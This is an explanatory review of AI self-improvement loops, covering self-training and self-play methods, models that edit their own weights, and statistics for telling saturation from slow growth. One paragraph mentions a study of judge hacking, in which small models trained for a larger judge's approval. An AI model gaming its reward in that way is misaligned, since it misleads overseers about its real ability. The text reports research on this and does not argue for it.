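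A few kilobytes can still change a model's scores a good deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7.6 billion parameters on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each and three passes through the set. That makes 204,552 verdicts of at most one bit each, or at most 26 kilobytes. Picking the best of seven learning rates added at most 2.8 bits. In one version, training adjusted only 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, which a fixed random scheme spread across the network. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. An update that small can hardly contain much new mathematics, so it more likely changed how the model used what it had already learned.

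The kind of information that enters a loop matters as well as the amount. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of training data for one model, Qwen3-8B, while matching the problems and the amount of data kept. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of the 22 competition problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training improved none, one or two, even when the model's own solutions were filtered using the correct answers, because the filter had almost no correct solutions to select. A stronger model can supply a line of reasoning that the weaker one would rarely produce. The comparison was inconclusive on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved.

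### Sorting real loops

STaR (2022) is the oldest well-known loop for language models. It is the filter-and-train loop described earlier, and it uses known answers as the filter. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes self-rewarding training (2024) as a loop in which the model judges its own outputs and learns from the resulting preferences. The prompts still derive from an external seed set.

Later loops removed the seed set. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) groups them by where the reward comes from. In Absolute Zero, the model proposes coding tasks and a program runs the code to check them. R-Zero replaces the program with a majority vote over the model's own answers. The J-Zero system also belongs to the "zero data" family, but it starts from an existing reward model and trains it further. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also relies on a reward model trained on preferences,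 and states that the highest performance its loop can reach depends on that model's judgement.

| Loop | Source of tasks | Evaluator | Outside information that reaches the model during the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | Reference answers | Verdicts based on the answers |
| Self-rewarding training | Model, from seed prompts | The model itself | None |
| Absolute Zero | Model | Code executor | Results of running code |
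| R-Zero | Model | Majority vote | None |
| Language Self-Play | Model | Preference-trained reward model | Scores from the reward model |
| J-Zero | Model | Ready-made reward model, trained further | What the original reward model had learned |

The table leaves out human repairs and checkpoint choices, which could affect any of these loops.

R-Zero comes closest to the closed loop of the theorem. One copy of the model writes questions from a fixed prompt, another answers each several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a fraction p of the answers agree with that label, the question's reward is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which keeps the questions hard but also favours questions whose labels are doubtful. The 80,000 votes in a round of the size above would carry information about the model's habits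 but would add nothing about X to what the model already contained.

A loop's inputs can't always be inferred from its name. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a loop based on R-Zero checked answers against the known solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, so that run belongs with STaR, which also uses known answers.

### Is a verifier outside data?

Li and colleagues treat a signal as external if it carries information about the task and does not change along with the model. A code executor and a frozen judge both qualify. By this standard, only self-rewarding training and R-Zero are closed loops. A closed loop can never gain information about the task and can at most make better use of the information it already has.

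The alternative is to treat the verifier as part of a fixed environment. Every result a code executor will ever return follows from the code it receives and from a program that existed before the first round. Finzi and colleagues cite the relevant bound from algorithmic information theory. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. Running a program f on x therefore adds at most about the length of f, however long it runs. A verdict can carry one bit to the model while adding nothing to the model and executor taken together.

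An experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) fits this second view. It used explicit search, with no neural network, to repair small logic programs. There were 2,187 possible targets, so identifying one takes about 11 bits. The search needed 1,094 calls to the verifier on average when the feedback was only pass or fail, and about 10 when the verifier also returned an input on which the program failed. The richer feedback did not expand the set of targets the search could eventually reach, which grew only when the search was allowed to edit more of the program.

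Without some limit, however, the second view makes almost everything part of the environment. A frozen stronger model also existed before the first round, so a loop that learned from its solutions would count as closed, even though those solutions were the input that made the difference in Xu and colleagues' comparison. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, whereas a frozen judge with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and those parameters contain what it learned from human preferences.

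It is more useful to separate explicit rules from stored answers, preferences and knowledge. Absolute Zero can then be called closed, provided the description names its executor. STaR and Language Self-Play take in no new human labels while they run, but they rely on human data collected beforehand, which limits how far they can improve. STaR can learn nothing more from its answer file once the model reproduces every answer in it. For loops with a fixed judge, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds early gains followed by convergence to the verifier's knowledge, including its errors, although the proof covers only linear regression. A code executor has no comparable store to exhaust. If a loop like Absolute Zero stalls while its executor works correctly, the more likely causes are the tasks the model writes and the model's own limits.

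## How long the gains last in multi-round runs

The rules of a game, or a program that runs code, can check new attempts indefinitely, so a self-improvement loop that uses either could in principle keep improving for a very long time. Many published runs stop after three or four rounds, but a few have lasted long enough to show how the gains change from round to round.

### AlphaZero and long addition

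AlphaZero shows the clearest long rise. This DeepMind program learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, starting from random play. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. Guided by the network, a search then explores the position several hundred times and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the games' results. Only the network's weights carry over to the next games, where the improved network helps the search find better moves again. The rules determine every result exactly, and the opponent is always as strong as the player, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

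In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) trained the chess version of their algorithm for 700,000 steps, which took about nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after about 300,000 steps and gained little after that. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. Stockfish had played no part in the training, so the match was an independent test.

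Stronger engines have appeared since AlphaZero, so its curve flattened short of perfect play, and the 839 draws don't mean it had run out of chess to learn. The size of the network probably mattered. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for Go alone, got further with a network twice as deep that trained for 40 days instead of three. AlphaZero needed people to enlarge its network, so it did reach a plateau in chess, though one above every human player.

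Addition problems can always be made harder by using longer numbers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers of up to ten digits. In each round, the model added slightly longer numbers than it had seen before, then trained on its own answers. Over many rounds, the models reached 100-digit numbers with no apparent levelling off. The researchers could check every round against sums they computed themselves, without including those sums in the training data.

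Errors can ruin a loop like this because each round trains on the previous round's mistakes. If a model gets each digit wrong with probability 0.001, it gets 99% of 10-digit sums right but only about 90% of 100-digit sums. Where errors were a problem, Lee and colleagues used two filters. One dropped suspiciously short answers, and the other kept only answers on which several separately trained models agreed.

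### Language models that train on their own answers

R-Zero also relies on agreement, here among several answers from the same model, but its gains end much sooner. Its developers, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), reported rising scores over three rounds. When Chu and colleagues reran it on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, the average score over benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following rose from 44.9 to a peak of 49.6 at round two, then declined.

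Huang and colleagues also compared the loop's training labels with a stronger model's answers. About 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. R-Zero's reward favours questions with doubtful labels, whereas Lee and colleagues lengthened their sums gradually and kept to ones the model nearly always got right.

Known answers remove most of this problem. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared three loops that check each final answer against a reference. STaR makes one attempt at each problem, while ReST-EM makes ten and keeps every correct one. Their own method, HSIR, also rescues some failed attempts and discards repetitive solutions. They ran all three on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each model first trained on about 1,000 solutions written by a stronger model,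 DeepSeek-R1. Every round then restarted from the original weights and trained on those solutions plus the latest self-written ones, so only the data carried over between rounds.

*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter evaluator. Its 7-billion-parameter model rewrites mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The loop favours valid rewrites that are shorter, have more separate parts or name fewer outside lemmas, and trains a separate model for each aim. Both the weights and a store of earlier rewrites carry over to the next round.

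The table gives test scores by round. For the first three loops, the scores are accuracies averaged over the three models and two subjects. For ImProver 2, they are average improvements per held-out theorem, taking the best of 16 attempts.

| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (%) | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 | – |
| ReST-EM (%) | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 | – |
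| HSIR, fine-tuning version (%) | 62.45 | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 | – |
| ImProver 2, proof steps saved | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| ImProver 2, separate parts added | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| ImProver 2, named lemmas removed | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

HSIR gained 6.7 points in its first round, 1.5 in its second and 0.7 in its third. Zhong and colleagues extended one case, the smallest model on MedQA, to five rounds. They found that STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, while HSIR kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts, which they interpret as a sign of an upper bound. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance. Between rounds two and three, HSIR's accuracy in this case rose from 46.50% to 46.58%, or one more correct answer on a test of 1,273 questions.

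ImProver 2 peaked at round two or three on every measure. Ahuja and colleagues report the best round for each measure, so the peaks probably overstate the gains a little. The decline afterwards can be large, and in round four the model lost a third of its gain in splitting proofs into parts.

### Fifty rounds without training

The longest of the language-model runs changes no weights. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model attempt the same problem repeatedly, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Only this record persists, and it is used only for that problem.

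Most of the experiments stopped at 20 rounds, but some continued to 50 with three OpenAI models from 2025: GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and o3-mini. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the average gain was 16.7 points over the first 20 rounds and 2.2 points over the next 30. On 200 problems from OmniMath, a harder collection, the average gains were 21.2 and 3.5 points. Progress per round after round 20 was about a tenth of what it had been before. The late gain on AIME amounts to two more problems solved in total across the three models.

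Part of the early gain comes from the information that feedback reveals about the correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, models scored 99.5% when told after each attempt whether they were right, compared with 80.0% without feedback and 81.0% when they criticised their own answers. A model told that its answer is wrong can eliminate that option and try another, so it can get a nearly perfect score with very little knowledge of science. Tu and colleagues treat this condition as an upper bound, since real users rarely have the answers.

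The main results report the best of 20 rounds, which favours any procedure that produces varied answers. In one test, GPT-5 mini received feedback that its answer was wrong every time, whatever it answered. Its best round on AIME still scored 91.7%, close to the 93.3% it reached with its own criticism. The weaker o4-mini did depend on the content of the feedback, and its score fell from 91.1% to 83.3%.

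### Models that edit their own weights

Two groups published work in November 2026 in which a model with 27 billion parameters rewrites its own weights directly. The model studies its own answers and internal activity, then writes a short program that changes the weights, whereas in ordinary training an algorithm works out how each weight should change.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B eight such sessions. In each, the model could test its edit on practice problems and then either submit it or withdraw. It withdrew five times. Two of the three edits it submitted significantly raised its accuracy on 490 problems that no session had used, each answered eight times. The edit from session two raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the one from session eight by 6.6, from about 57% to 64%.

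Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use never fell as it rose over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one, so the edits did not build on each other. If the sessions were independent, three submitted edits would appear in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six. The best edit was also a narrow repair. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit on answer length (in one case it wrote the same sentence 549 times), and the edit made this less common by changing one setting uniformly in many of the model's layers. This kind of gain ends when no more answers are lost to repetition.

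In the second study, the edits do accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) ran five rounds with Qwen3.8-27B. In each round, eight separate sessions each produced one candidate edit. The loop scored all eight on 500 mathematics problems that the model could not read, and merged the best edit into the weights if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next candidates. The score on these selection problems rose from 73.95% to 75.15%, 75.65%, 75.75% and 76.45% over the first four rounds, and no candidate improved on it in the fifth.

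On 500 other problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of 1.45 points compared with 2.50 on the selection problems. Luck in selection could explain the difference between the two gains. Each score is based on 2,000 answers, and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts suggests that chance decides whether this model answers correctly on only about a seventh of the problems. The random error of a score is then roughly 0.4 points, and the best of 41 equally good systems would appear about 0.9 points better than the first. The gain on the 500 other problems is more than twice its likely random error, so it is probably real, but small.

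Zhang and Li recorded accuracy on the untouched problems after every round but published only the first and last figures. Their results therefore support a product claim but can't show whether the gains accumulated.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a model that controls a robot or similar agent. The agent found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps, reduced it with one small edit, and rejected its other edits. That edit was still in place several nights later, which shows that a gain can last but does not show that further gains follow.

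### Why the curves bend

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these shapes: the useful tasks run out, the labels get worse, or easy examples crowd out hard ones.

Liu and colleagues give the first a mathematical form. They study a loop with a correct verifier and ask what accuracy they can guarantee after each round. Leaving out a small correction, if the current accuracy is x, the next one is with high probability at least

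(1 − γ) − k/√x.

Here γ is the largest share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average. The value of k is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions the loop uses per round. The guarantee rises with x, because a better model gets more training data.

With invented values of γ = 0.05 and k = 0.15 and a starting accuracy of 30%, the guaranteed accuracy is 67.6% after one round, 76.8% after two, 77.9% after three and 78.0% after four. Nearly all the gain comes in the first two rounds, much as in HSIR. Using four times as many questions halves k and raises the final accuracy to 87%, but no number of questions can raise it above 95%. A model that starts below about 3% gets no useful guarantee, because it has too few correct answers to learn from.

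These figures are lower limits on accuracy, so a real loop may do better. They explain why a curve might flatten, but not why several of the curves above fell.

Worsening labels explain R-Zero's decline well, but they can't explain every decline, because ImProver 2 also declined even though Lean checked every proof. STaR is an intermediate case because it checks only final answers. MedQA questions have four options, so a model can reason badly, guess correctly and train on the bad reasoning.

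Ahuja and colleagues attribute ImProver 2's decline to saturation. They suggest that once the model has learned the common ways to tidy a proof, later rounds offer fewer new ones and concentrate on narrow or noisy examples. Their other figures suggest that broken proofs also contributed. For the model that removes lemmas, the share of test theorems with a valid rewrite was 75% before training, 46% after round two and 37% after round three. Between rounds two and three, the share with a rewrite that was both valid and better fell from 10.6% to 6.9%. Larger edits bring larger gains when they work, but they also break more proofs, and by round three the losses outweighed the gains.

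Zhong and colleagues favour the third explanation. Even their largest model found no correct solution in ten attempts for more than 500 of about 8,300 medical questions, while easy questions supplied most of the training data. Each further round therefore mostly trains the model on what it can already do. To counter this, HSIR searches failed solutions for a step that states the correct answer, cuts the text there and asks the model to finish. For nearly 70% of the questions without a correct solution, at least one failed solution contained such a step.

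This is a better test than a curve alone because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. After one round on MedQA, the smallest model scored 41.6% with ReST-EM, 44.5% with rescued solutions added, 42.7% with repetitive solutions removed instead, and 45.3% with both. Rescuing solutions to hard questions therefore accounted for most of the gain. But Zhong and colleagues compared these methods for only one round, so the results show that rescue gives a higher start, but not whether it also prevents the later fall. Rescue is also less selective than it looks, because a long, wavering solution to a four-option question may name every option in turn, and the method will cut it off at the right one whether or not the reasoning supports it.

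### What the long rises have in common

AlphaZero and the addition models had tasks that grew harder as they improved, and evaluators or labels that stayed reliable on the harder tasks. Each loop that stopped early lacked at least one of these. R-Zero generates harder questions, but its majority vote becomes less reliable as they get harder. ImProver 2 has an exact checker but a fixed collection of theorems, and STaR, ReST-EM and HSIR have fixed questions with fixed answers.

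The two long runs also had a way to get from a solved task to a slightly harder one. In arithmetic addition, the same rule for carrying applies to the hundredth digit as to the tenth. In chess, search turns a fairly good player into a better one for the network to imitate. Most of what people ask of a language model has no comparable way to progress. For example, more rounds of training on medical questions do not make a new kind of illness a small extension of those already covered.

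None of the runs is both long and general. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites on several kinds of task, but its underlying models never changed. J-Zero comes closest. It improved over ten rounds on both mathematics and open-ended writing while training its judge along with its other parts. However, Chu and colleagues stopped each run when its benchmark average began to drop and kept the last version before the drop, so they chose the result partly by its scores on those benchmarks. The ten rounds also gave the answering model only 150 training steps in total, whereas AlphaZero was still getting stronger at chess after 200,000.

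## Telling saturation from slow growth in a short run

J-Zero's scores were still rising at round ten, and HSIR's at round five. A rising curve may be approaching a ceiling, or it may keep rising without limit, but more and more slowly. Over a few rounds, the two cases can look almost identical.

### Four curve shapes

In these formulas, S is the score after t rounds, S₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. Researchers estimate the other constants from the data.

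| Shape | Formula | Pattern | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating exponential | S = A − (A − S₀)e^(−rt) | The gap to A shrinks by the same fraction every round | A |
| Logistic, in log time | S = S₀ + (A − S₀)/(1 + (m/t)^B) | Slow, then fast, then slow, with half the rise done at t = m | A |
| Power law | S = A − D/t^B | Each doubling of t divides the gap to A by 2^B | A |
| Logarithm | S = S₀ + b ln(1 + t) | Each doubling of 1 + t adds the same number of points | None |

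Plotted against the logarithm of time, the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight, so it looks like logarithmic growth, while its tail is close to a power law. A short run covers only one stretch of the curve, so a researcher who sees only the middle can easily conclude that there is no ceiling.

Some researchers derive a shape from a theory of how loops improve. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how agents improve over long runs on a task, gets the logistic from the rule

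dy/d(ln t) = βy(1 − y),

where y is the share of the maximum score already reached. Progress depends both on what already works (y) and on what is left to gain (1 − y). This shape fitted the data best. The one candidate with no ceiling fitted by far the worst, because many of the tasks levelled off within the run.

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) arrive at the saturating exponential instead. They compare a model's single answers with the best answers it can pick from several of its own. Training on the picked answers narrows this gap. If the gap closes at a rate proportional to its size, it shrinks exponentially, and improvement stops at a limit that one can estimate from the early rounds. Sun and colleagues support the assumption of proportionality with measurements on small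 models. If the rate were proportional to the square of the gap, the gap would shrink as a power law, and the same early data would give a different limit.

A curve can also lack a ceiling and still be flat for practical purposes. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) describes 500 rounds of a program-editing loop on each of 47 engineering tasks. The chance of a new best score in round t was proportional to 1/t, and the k-th improvement on a task was about 1/k the size of the first. The median task had seven improvements. Neither pattern implies a ceiling, but if both continued, a typical task would need 13 more improvements, over more than a hundred million rounds, to gain as much again as it did from the first. Independent draws from an unchanging set of proposals would also produce a rate of 1/t, so the pattern is not evidence that the proposals were getting better.

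### A worked example

Suppose a loop starts at 40%, and its true scores follow one of two curves:

saturating: 40 + 10(1 − e^(−0.5t))

logarithmic: 40 + 5.2 ln(1 + t)

The first can never pass 50%. The second has no ceiling in the formula, although a real percentage must stop at 100.

| Round | Saturating | Logarithmic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 0.6 |
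| 4 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 55.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 10.4 |

The gains shrink on both curves, so shrinking gains like HSIR's, which Zhong and colleagues took as a sign of an upper bound, do not by themselves show a ceiling. The curves differ in the ratio of each gain to the one before, which stays at 61% on the saturating curve but rises from 59% to 71%, 78% and 82% on the logarithmic one. Nobody could measure these ratios reliably when the gains are only a point or two.

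On a test of n questions, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 questions and a score near 50%, that is 2.2 points, more than three times the largest gap in the first five rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide, which requires

n = 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d².

At round 5, where the gap is 0.138 points, a test needs about a million questions to detect it. It needs about 3,000 at round 10 and about 180 at round 50. A 500-question test at round 10 would detect the gap only about one time in five.

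Combining rounds 1 to 5 reduces the requirement to about 22,000 fresh questions per round. Researchers can reduce it further by reusing the same questions in every round, since a hard question is hard for every version of the model, and by having the model attempt each question several times. But more questions don't reduce the variation between runs. If scores from repeated runs of the same loop had a standard deviation of one point, then even with a perfect test, separating the curves would take about 400 full runs at round 5 and two at round 10.

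This calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the researcher already knows both formulas and only has to choose between them. In practice, the constants have to be estimated from the same few points. Suppose the true curve is logarithmic and there is no measurement error. A saturating exponential fitted to the start and the first five rounds misses every point by less than 0.2 and puts the ceiling at about 51%. Fitted to ten rounds, it puts the ceiling at about 53%. The true curve has no ceiling and passes 60% by round 50. A fitted ceiling that keeps rising as rounds are added is a sign that the shape is wrong, but seeing it requires extra rounds.

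### Other things that bend a curve

If a loop improves at a steady rate but its test is too easy, its scores will still level off. The log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of answering correctly, have no upper limit. If a model's log-odds rise by 0.4 every round from a start of 50%, its score goes to 60%, 69%, 77%, 83% and 88%, and reaches 98% at round ten. The first round adds ten points and the tenth adds less than one, though the model's log-odds rose by the same amount in each.

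A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions can produce a plateau in the middle of a run. The model solves the easy questions, then improves for many rounds before it can answer any of the hard ones, and its score stays flat until it does. Anyone who stopped the run during the plateau would wrongly conclude that the model had saturated.

An average can keep rising because of progress in a few tasks after most have stopped improving. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), when gains are already small, halving the average gain reduces the number of improving tasks to about 30% of the original number, and halving it again reduces it to about 9%.

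The choice of score also matters, because the best score so far rises more and more slowly even in a null loop, where nothing improves. The round that produces the best score can also vary widely. When Tu and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 30 competition problems for 20 rounds, its best score came at round 6 when given its own criticism, round 13 when told whether each answer was right, and round 19 when given both.

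### Comparing fits when there are few points

The usual way to choose between fitted curves is to reward a close fit and penalise extra constants, since a more flexible curve always fits better. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, does this. For n points with normally distributed errors, it is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where RSS is the sum of the squared misses and k is the number of estimated constants, including the size of the noise. The curve with the lower AIC is the better choice.

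*SCOPE* (2026) describes a self-play loop for open-ended work such as research reports and planning. With Qwen3-8B, the average benchmark score was 37.7 at the start and 39.7, 41.9, 43.1 and 43.9 after each of the first four rounds. A saturating exponential fitted to these five points has an AIC about 3 lower than a fitted logarithm, which would normally count as modest evidence for a ceiling. The fitted ceiling is about 46.8.

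AIC is reliable only when there are many more data points than fitted parameters. The standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. The saturating curve has three constants plus the noise variance, so k is 4, and with five points the correction divides by zero. Five points are too few to show how much of the curve's better fit comes from its flexibility.

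A more direct check is to hold back some later rounds and see which curve predicts them better. Both curves predict a score of about 45.2 at round six, and the actual score was 44.8. The forecasts differ by less than 0.1 and both are about 0.4 too high, so round six doesn't show which curve is right. By round 50 they would be more than six points apart. *SCOPE* presents the gains through round six as evidence that the loop's improvement is sustainable, but the same gains also fit a curve that is more than three quarters of the way to its ceiling.

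### When early points predicted the end

With far more data, curve fitting can work well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). They called their training method ScaleRL. They fitted the logistic in log time to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the rest, with C for computation in place of t:

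R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The fit put the ceiling A at 0.645, and the second half of the run closely followed the forecast. Moving the start of the fitting range from 1,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours didn't change the estimate of A.

A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, although the actual curve was levelling off near 0.65. With the later starting point, the estimate fell to 0.74. It was correct only when Khatri and colleagues restricted the fit to a late stretch of training, when a forecast was less useful.

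The logistic succeeded partly because the measurements were good. The fit used about 75 evaluations, each based on 16,000 answers, so the random error from sampling answers was at most 0.4 points. Most learned loops have five or ten evaluations, with several times that error.

The forecast was also less ambitious than a doubling of computation suggests. In the fitted curve, half the total rise is complete at about 10,900 GPU-hours, 93% by 50,000, where the fitting stopped, and 98% by 100,000. The curve had already bent by the end of the fitted data, and what remained was to estimate where it would level off. Forecasting would have been much harder if the data had ended at 10,000 GPU-hours.

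The model also trained on the same problems throughout, with the same method for checking answers. A loop that writes new tasks or retrains its judge every round changes these conditions, so its later rounds may follow a different curve from its earlier ones. For example, two versions of J-Zero had similar scores for three rounds before the one with a frozen judge levelled off.

Even under fixed conditions, forecasts can fail without warning. In the same study, a run with an older training method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers reached the length limit. A curve fitted to the smooth rise before that point would not have predicted a downturn.

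A curve that fits a short run well may not show whether improvement will saturate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. For both copies, the logistic and a logarithm fitted almost equally well, accounting for over 99% of the variation on average, so the fits gave no clear indication of which copy would saturate. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithm, while the other saturated.

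Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings also depended on choices that should not matter, such as the unit of computation. On a coding benchmark, the second copy's estimated ceiling was 48.5% with computation measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with it measured in training steps. Its score at step 200 was 36.7%, so the estimated room for improvement was either 11.8 points or 1.3. They warn against reading such numbers as long-run limits.

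An accurate fitted ceiling depends on the whole training set-up, not just the model. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling of one method from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. *SWE-growth* (2026) reports a smaller effect from adding tasks to a loop that trains software agents. With 101, 400 and 1,000 source tasks, the loop reached 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% on a software-repair benchmark, and the larger collections supported more rounds of improvement. The loop trained on 101 tasks had therefore reached a plateau that people could raise by supplying more tasks.

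### Designing a run that can tell the difference

A researcher who suspects that the test is causing the plateau can switch to harder questions. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) builds this switch into its self-improvement loop. The loop registers a plateau when the smoothed gain per unit of new training data has stayed below a threshold for several rounds in a row. It then moves through a sequence of measurements, starting with a finer diagnosis of the same skill, then harder problems, then related tasks. If the harder problems reveal progress that the old ones missed, the old test caused the plateau. For an audit, the researcher has to fix the sequence before the run, because anyone who looks for a new test whenever scores level off will eventually find one on which they rise.

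Plotting log-odds instead of percentages removes the flattening caused by the 100% limit, but estimates near that limit are still less precise. On 500 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.34 at 98%, where it nearly equals a full round's progress in the steady example above. Ratings based on matches between versions, like chess ratings, have no maximum, but they measure only how well a version does against the opponents it meets.

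The number of rounds should also be fixed in advance. *SWE-growth* stops training when scores level off on a development set separate from its two benchmarks, which keeps the benchmarks clean but would miss any later rise in scores. *StudyBench* (2026) is more informative because it ran loops well past the point where they flattened. It tested five loops meant to improve Qwen3-8B by studying textbooks, with budgets from 8 to 614 GPU-hours, and all five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. Only one loop, which builds up written notes without changing the model's weights, was repeated with different random seeds. Of its three seeds, one dropped late in the run and another recovered, and either curve alone could have suggested a trend that the three together do not support.

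Khatri and colleagues used three full runs of ScaleRL to measure how much their estimated ceiling varied, and settled on a margin of two points either way. That margin is almost as large as the gap at round 10 in the worked example, even though ScaleRL was chosen partly for its stability.

The strongest test is to publish a forecast and then run the rounds it covers. After ten rounds of the worked example, a researcher could publish the predictions for round 20, which are 50.0% from the saturating curve and 55.8% from the logarithmic curve. A test of about 600 questions would have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, provided that scores vary between reruns by much less than the 5.8-point gap. If the score were 53%, neither curve would be right.

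Scores that rise in ten straight rounds on a proper audit are good evidence that the loop improved. If all eleven versions, counting the starting one, were equally good and their errors independent, their scores would come out in rising order only about once in 40 million runs. Ten rounds can also rule out a ceiling that the loop reaches quickly. Between rounds 5 and 10, the saturating curve in the example gains only 0.8 points while the logarithmic one gains 3.2, so a precise enough test would distinguish them. But a loop whose ceiling is a few points higher, or that approaches its ceiling more slowly, could also rise in all ten rounds, and fitting a curve to those rounds would not reliably predict whether the next forty would add ten points or none.

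## Whether the loop adds abilities or sharpens old ones

A model's score can rise for ten rounds on a proper audit without the loop adding any new ability. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in twenty attempts to nineteen in twenty. The model could already solve the problem sometimes, and training made it more reliable. This is called sharpening. It is useful, but a loop that only sharpens has a plateau set by its starting model.

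### How sharpening works

Language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and sharpening exploits this difference. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* describes methods for doing this. In the simplest, the model writes N answers to each question, rates them itself and trains on the one it rates highest. It can then produce in one attempt an answer that used to take N attempts. Even a crude rating, the probability the model assigns to its own complete answer, often picked better answers than the usual method of choosing the most likely next word at each step. The method depends on coverage, meaning that the starting model must give good answers often enough for them to appear among the N. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work with less coverage.

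Comparing two ordinary scores can reveal sharpening. Sampled accuracy is a model's score when it picks words partly at random, and greedy accuracy is its score when it always picks the most likely word. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with a larger model as judge. After 50 training steps, their sampled accuracy had risen by 13 and 23 points, but their greedy accuracy had risen by only 0.4 and 3.5, which could easily be chance. Training had mostly made the sampled answers more like the greedy answers the models already gave. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the greedy accuracy of the larger of the two trained models rose by 5.4 points after 150 steps. Even this gain may not be a new ability, because the most likely answer may have changed to one the model already gave occasionally.

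### The pass@k test

A more direct test is to give both models many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the earlier model catches up with the later one when k is large, the later model was ahead only in reliability.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each problem

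pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct attempts out of 8 and k = 4, 15 of the 70 choices contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 79%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into 1 − (1 − p)^4 would give 68%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

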